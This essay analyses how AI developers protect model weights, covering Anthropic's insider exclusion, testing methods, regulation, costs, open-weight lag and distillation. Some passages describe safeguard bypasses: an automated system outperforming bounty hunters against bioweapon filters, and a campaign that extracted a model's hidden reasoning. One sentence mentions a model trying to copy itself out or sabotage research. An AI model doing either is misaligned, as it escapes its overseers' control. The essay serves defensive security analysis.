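In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" (people who have or can request access to systems that process weights) from the threats covered by ASL-3. It gave two main reasons in its changelog, both about models that help with weapons. First, it said the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause than theft. Second, it said the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because one thief who publishes the weights makes them available to everyone.

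In late 2025 Anthropic announced that it would offer its models through Microsoft's cloud as well as Amazon's and Google's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. After the announcement, a critic argued publicly that this had to include teams at the three cloud companies, and that Anthropic probably could not keep them out. The critic said that such a team, with a senior executive's backing, could get to the machines that run Claude, alter the visitor records and extract the weights. The critic put the chance that any of the three companies would think this worth the risk within a year at only about 6 percent, but the policy made no exception for capable attackers who were unlikely to try.

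Anthropic staff gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. One was that ASL-3 protections cover every cloud environment. The other was that the May change had put this attack out of scope, because insiders can include people at partner companies. The employee who gave the second reply later narrowed it, saying that partner staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights were in scope. The employee's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them.

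A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can log in to a customer's machine. An outside security firm examined the design and found no gaps. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of getting past such protections, and the TEE.fail attack supports this.

Both sides have a point about the wording. The phrase "access to systems that process model weights" literally describes a technician who can open the server. On that reading, the exclusion applies to a great many people at three other companies, including the espionage teams best placed to steal the weights, which few readers would have guessed. If the phrase means only people with permission to use the weights, Anthropic's promise covers those teams, and whether Anthropic kept it is a technical question.

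Public evidence cannot yet show whether the defences work. The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that they do, since a theft may go unnoticed. Outsiders could judge better if they knew how many people outside Anthropic have authorised access to the weights, and whether each cloud provider keeps the weights in hardware-encrypted memory.

A direct test would be better. If the cloud company agreed, testers with a technician's badge and tools could try to extract a harmless file from a server set up exactly like the real ones. An independent reviewer could then publish what the testers were allowed to do and whether they succeeded, without describing the server. Anthropic's current policy no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 must withstand, so the dispute about compliance has mostly lapsed, but the servers still need protecting.

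### An estimate from 2025

In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a rough estimate that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that the estimate was her own and that no lab states its level publicly.

The estimate is now dated, and there seems to be no newer public one. Labs have added many controls since then, but attackers have also gained much more capable AI tools. A single level also hides differences between a lab's systems, because a lab could protect its storage at SL3 and leave its office network at SL1.

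Developers' reports on their own progress are more recent but need careful reading. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the old wording of each goal beside the result, so outsiders can compare them. One goal was to simulate working under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. In October 2026 Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical controls. The company deserves credit for disclosing this, though a stricter assessor might have called the goal half met.

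### Ways to test a defence

In a *penetration test*, hired specialists spend a few days or weeks looking for weaknesses in an agreed set of systems. This is a good way to find flaws, but it doesn't cover systems outside that set, such as the METR researcher's server, which nobody would have listed.

A *standing attack team*, or red team, works more like a real intruder. It picks its own route over weeks or months, and most of the defenders don't know about it, so it also tests whether they can detect an attack. Google's examples of what SL2+ may include are exercises that imitate attacks by well-resourced groups. In its plans for ASL-3, Anthropic said it would hire outside teams to imitate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and would try to break into its own buildings.

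A *bounty* is a reward for outsiders who report flaws. The researcher who found METR's database bug received one. Bounties bring in many more people than a company could hire, but these people can normally attack only what the public can reach, which should not include the weights.

Automation may change this balance. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with its bounty hunters on 24 combinations of a question and a filter that blocks answers about biological weapons. The system did better on 23 and tied on the other, and it took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The test covered only filters, but AI agents have already broken into a network at Hugging Face.

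An *independent audit* compares a company's practices with a standard, so it can only be as demanding as the standard. About once a year, Anthropic will pay an outside party to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a good result would not show that the weights are safe.

Anthropic also plans outside reviews of its risk reports, in which the reviewers see nearly everything and publish their opinion. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk, or if the trust that oversees the company asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, but the policy does not require any of them to know how to break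 into a network. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting until such reviews are routine.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the defences than a successful one, which proves there is a hole. Suppose a red team makes five independent attempts to steal the weights and all fail. If each attempt had a 45 percent chance of success, all five would still fail about 5 percent of the time (0.55^5), so the result can't rule out a success rate that high at the usual 95 percent standard. Ruling out a success rate of 5 percent or more would take 59 attempts, all of them failures. Real intruders may also be more skilled than the testers. Outsiders can learn more from how far each attempt got and how soon somebody noticed it.

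### How much to publish

Anthropic withholds parts of its roadmap to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This worry is reasonable, because an intruder who knows which product protects the laptops can buy a copy and practise on it, and one who knows the exact egress cap can stay just below it.

But critics also need details. The argument about cloud staff was possible only because Anthropic had published a list of attackers and a definition of insiders, and it stalled when Anthropic could not discuss its partners. Other labs also learn from published designs, and staff have more reason to fix a weakness that outsiders know about. Saltzer and Schroeder made open design one of their eight principles in 1975, arguing that protection should depend on keeping a few keys secret and not on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.

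Most of the information critics need is of little use to a thief. A developer could publish the class of attacker it plans for, which systems and partners its tests covered, how many test attacks succeeded, how long detection took, and how many accounts have permanent access to weights. It could withhold network maps, product names and unfixed flaws. An auditor can handle some of the cases in between, for example by confirming that copying out the full weights would take more than a certain number of days, without revealing the exact limit on outbound data transfer.

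### What the law requires

*European Union.* The EU's rules are the most specific about security. Developers of the most capable models can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must name the attackers their security should withstand, including both insiders and outside groups. Anthropic could not meet this duty with ASL-3's definition alone, and says it uses separate documents to cover legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

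The Code's list of measures includes encryption, tight limits on access, security reviews by outsiders, and a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights. Companies may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. They must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. Companies send the full framework to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only a summary.

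California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

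California requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence agency stole a model and ran it quietly, the developer might not have to report the theft under this rule. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition that covers any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, which would close this gap.

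New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law, including the requirement to publish a framework, but shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and imposes similar duties. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state does.

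The audits could give outsiders their first regular evidence that does not come from the developer. They will reveal more about security if auditors test the defences instead of only checking that the company kept its written promises. An auditor can test a promise of a named security level against named attackers, but a company that promised only "appropriate" security can pass without anyone testing whether its files can be stolen.

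## How much protection is worth the cost?

A company has to decide how strong its defences should be, even if they pass every audit. Protection takes money, staff and research time. Some attackers can also get much of what they want without stealing weights, by downloading an open model or training their own on a closed model's answers.

### What protection costs a developer

For the largest developers, time is scarcer than money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and expects to lose to its rivals unless its models automate AI research. If each of the roughly 150 engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work costs $1 million a year, six months of their work costs $75 million, less than 0.1 percent of that cash.

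A delay is harder to make up. The best public figure comes from Anthropic's share prospectus, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company put off training a new frontier base model by more than a month while it strengthened its safeguards against weight theft. It may have used the computers for other experiments in the meantime, so the real loss was perhaps smaller. But rivals are close enough that a month can decide who leads. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place in October 2026 on an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, with Google three points behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

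Thibault Sottiaux, a senior OpenAI executive who oversees product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to one anonymous source in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report doesn't give the number of engineers or the length of the assignment, so outsiders can't estimate how the move affected OpenAI's products. In November the company announced another security sprint, in which outside researchers will use OpenAI's own models to attack its defences. Such work may eventually need fewer engineers.

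Anthropic gave up a month for security, and OpenAI paused some research jobs in August until they could meet stricter rules. The claim by Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense is therefore wrong if taken literally. He is more convincing about the incentive. IFP, a US think tank, argues in an essay that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind competitors that don't, and that it bears only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its model. Both effects push spending below the level that would be best for everyone else.

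Strict security rules slow research by making researchers wait. Suppose a researcher can run an experiment and read the results in one working day, completing five a week. If each new program first needs a day of testing and approval, she completes only two or three, unless she can prepare the next one while she waits. The same one-day delay adds less than 2 percent to a 60-day training run. Strict rules therefore do the most harm where work consists of many short experiments, and waiting for approval slows AI agents the most because they can run far more experiments than a person can.

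### Would it slow safety research more?

Some safety researchers argue that protecting model weights against states would slow their work more than it would slow research on making models more capable. Much safety research consists of testing the strongest model available, such as by trying a new kind of safety training or looking for ways around a monitoring system. An older model is a poor substitute because the behaviour that worries researchers may appear only in the newest one. Researchers who want to make models more capable can often test their ideas first on small models, which need little protection.

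The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, gives this argument limited support. It applies the same strict rules to training, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) inside the isolated enclaves that hold the weights. The ban on unsigned code therefore applies both to researchers training the next model and to those studying the current one. Outside the enclaves, AI models may run experiments without full human review of the code, an exception meant mainly to keep automated AI research fast. Safety tests that need only prompts and answers could presumably use the same exception.

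Interpretability research would suffer more, because its measurements are so large. If a model has 100 layers that each produce 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token, a full record takes up 3.2 megabytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the text itself. The record of a 1,000-token answer would take 53 minutes to leave an enclave limited to 1 megabyte per second. Researchers can analyse the record inside the enclave and send out only a summary, but then they have to get every change to the analysis program tested and signed.

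Outside evaluators would probably lose the most. Under the draft, only people with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected zones without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. A cleared employee must accompany every visitor and log everything the visitor does. A developer can clear its own capability researchers in advance, but an evaluator who comes for four weeks will depend on escorts whom the company could assign to other work.

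Safety depends on how much safety research gets done before models reach a given level of ability. If strict security halves the pace of both safety and capability research, that amount stays the same. If it halves the pace of safety research but slows capability research by only a quarter, developers will have done a third less safety work by the time they reach that level. Nobody has published measurements of either slowdown, though Anthropic has built isolated prototype environments partly to find out how much they slow its work. A company racing its competitors may also give its fastest approvals to projects that earn money. It could prevent that by reserving some of the reviewers' time, and some of the permitted outgoing data, for safety research.

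Some of the security measures that cause delays also improve safety directly. Thiergart and colleagues observe that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research.

### Preparing now and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid most of these costs by separating preparation from use. Once the buildings and chips are ready, a developer could put SL5 in full into effect within six months of deciding to. The project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, sets a target of three to six months. It also predicts that, without a special effort, models will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5.

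IFP makes a similar proposal for the US government and argues that having the option does not in itself slow AI progress. Researchers can keep working as they do now while others design the chips and construct the buildings. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. At $30 billion, they would use nearly a quarter of Anthropic's cash, so cost does matter at this level. IFP wants the government to own the facilities and to start with small pilots that only run finished models. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need much stronger protection than its developer expected.

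The weak point is the timing of the decision. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that trend holds, a developer that needs six months to switch on SL5 has to decide while its models can handle tasks less than half as long as those it is worried about. It would have to accept the slowdown based on a forecast, with rivals close behind. A written trigger, agreed in advance and set well below the dangerous level, would make the decision harder to postpone. The weights also remain under the old protection during those six months, which gives a state that learns of the plan a reason to try to steal them before the switch.

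### The case against spending heavily on weights

Critics of heavy spending can point out that a model's abilities don't stay secret for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out a month earlier, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

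Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla reports an average gap of about four months on Epoch's index and calculates 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the hacking ability of the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with that of earlier closed models.

| What is compared | How far open weights trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
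| General ability, best open model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average gap | About 4 months | Mozilla, from Epoch's data |
| Length of task | About 4.4 months | Mozilla, from METR's data |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The gap may also be closing. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This extrapolation is fragile, and Mozilla itself reports that the gap reopens with each round of closed releases.

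Open models are already good enough to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Criminals can download this model today, so they don't need to break into a lab to get that ability.

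Rivals can also copy a model through distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and call this the core of the companies' strategy. They say that copying made the companies' development faster and cheaper, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies don't estimate how much of any model's ability came from copying.

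In the same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun by early July. The operators got the model to reproduce its hidden reasoning without breaking any encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

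Hiding a model's exact reasoning from customers is worth the trouble. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, compared copies of one small model trained on a stronger model's exact reasoning with copies trained on the summaries that customers see. The copies trained on exact reasoning generally did better on tests of security skills.

OpenAI has since made the reasoning much harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate of one kind of attack in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 54 percent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attackers did no better than the testers, a million attempts would collect about 2,000 pieces of reasoning instead of 540,000. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts. OpenAI also bans thousands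 to tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated copying.

O'Shei objects that this protection, by hiding the reasoning from customers, deprives them of an early sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions.

### What a few months are worth

Guarding a model's weights keeps its abilities out of other hands for a few months, though critics are right that it won't do so for years. Those months can be valuable because, while only the developer and its customers have the best hacking model, they can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals get anything as good. If a thief publishes the weights on the day of release, that period ends at once.

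Published estimates of the lag between closed and open models also understate what a thief could gain, because they cover only models that the public can use. If a developer uses a model internally for two months, and open models match it three months after its release, a thief who takes it on the first day of internal use is five months ahead of everyone who waits for an open equivalent. The most valuable models may never be released if a lab keeps them to automate its own research.

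Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a poorer substitute for stealing weights than the accusations suggest. Raschka dates the release of Claude Fable 5 to early June, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot AI turned Fable 5's outputs into training data in less than two months. Yet K3 only matched a score that a closed model had reached 95 days earlier, before Fable 5 came out. Stolen weights would have given Moonshot AI Fable 5's full ability immediately. Distillation also takes chips and engineers, which a criminal group may not have, and it doesn't work on a model that the attacker can't query.

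The reply that stolen weights come without safeguards is weaker, because anyone can also train the refusals out of an open model. The thief gains an unguarded model several months ahead of any other. That lead matters a great deal if the newest model has just become able to help with a biological weapon, but very little if it has only improved at office work.

The lag between open and closed models partly depends on security. Open models might trail by more if nobody copied closed ones, and by less if weights were easy to steal. If developers relaxed their defences, today's 93-day lag could shrink.

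### Different holders, different answers

A large developer can afford nearly every measure that costs money but not research time. It should limit outgoing data, remove permanent access and give agents narrow permissions, however capable open models are. Measures that slow research need a stronger justification. Open models will match a model already on sale within months, so isolating it from all networks would do more harm than good. The case for isolation is much stronger for an unreleased model that can speed up AI research or help design weapons. The developer also has to watch for distillation, because a rival will take the easiest route that remains.

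The argument from open weights hardly matters for a small evaluator. It holds no weights, and developers lend it unreleased models, versions without safeguards, and raw reasoning, none of which anyone can download. OpenAI's experiment suggests that stored transcripts with raw reasoning would be good training data for a rival. Staff time is also limited. METR's security lead and one planned engineer would make up about 6 percent of an organisation of roughly 30 people, so they have few hours to waste on the wrong measures. An evaluator should therefore protect keys and transcripts first, and turn down access that it can't protect.

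A lab with a modest model can ask what a thief could do with a stolen copy that he couldn't do with the best free download. If the answer is nothing, ordinary protection is enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models commercially successful, so many labs will find that ordinary protection is enough for a general model. It is not enough for a small model trained on dangerous biological data or private medical records, because no free download replaces it. The lab should repeat the comparison every few months, because as open models improve, it may be able to move a general model out of its most protected zone and save its researchers time.
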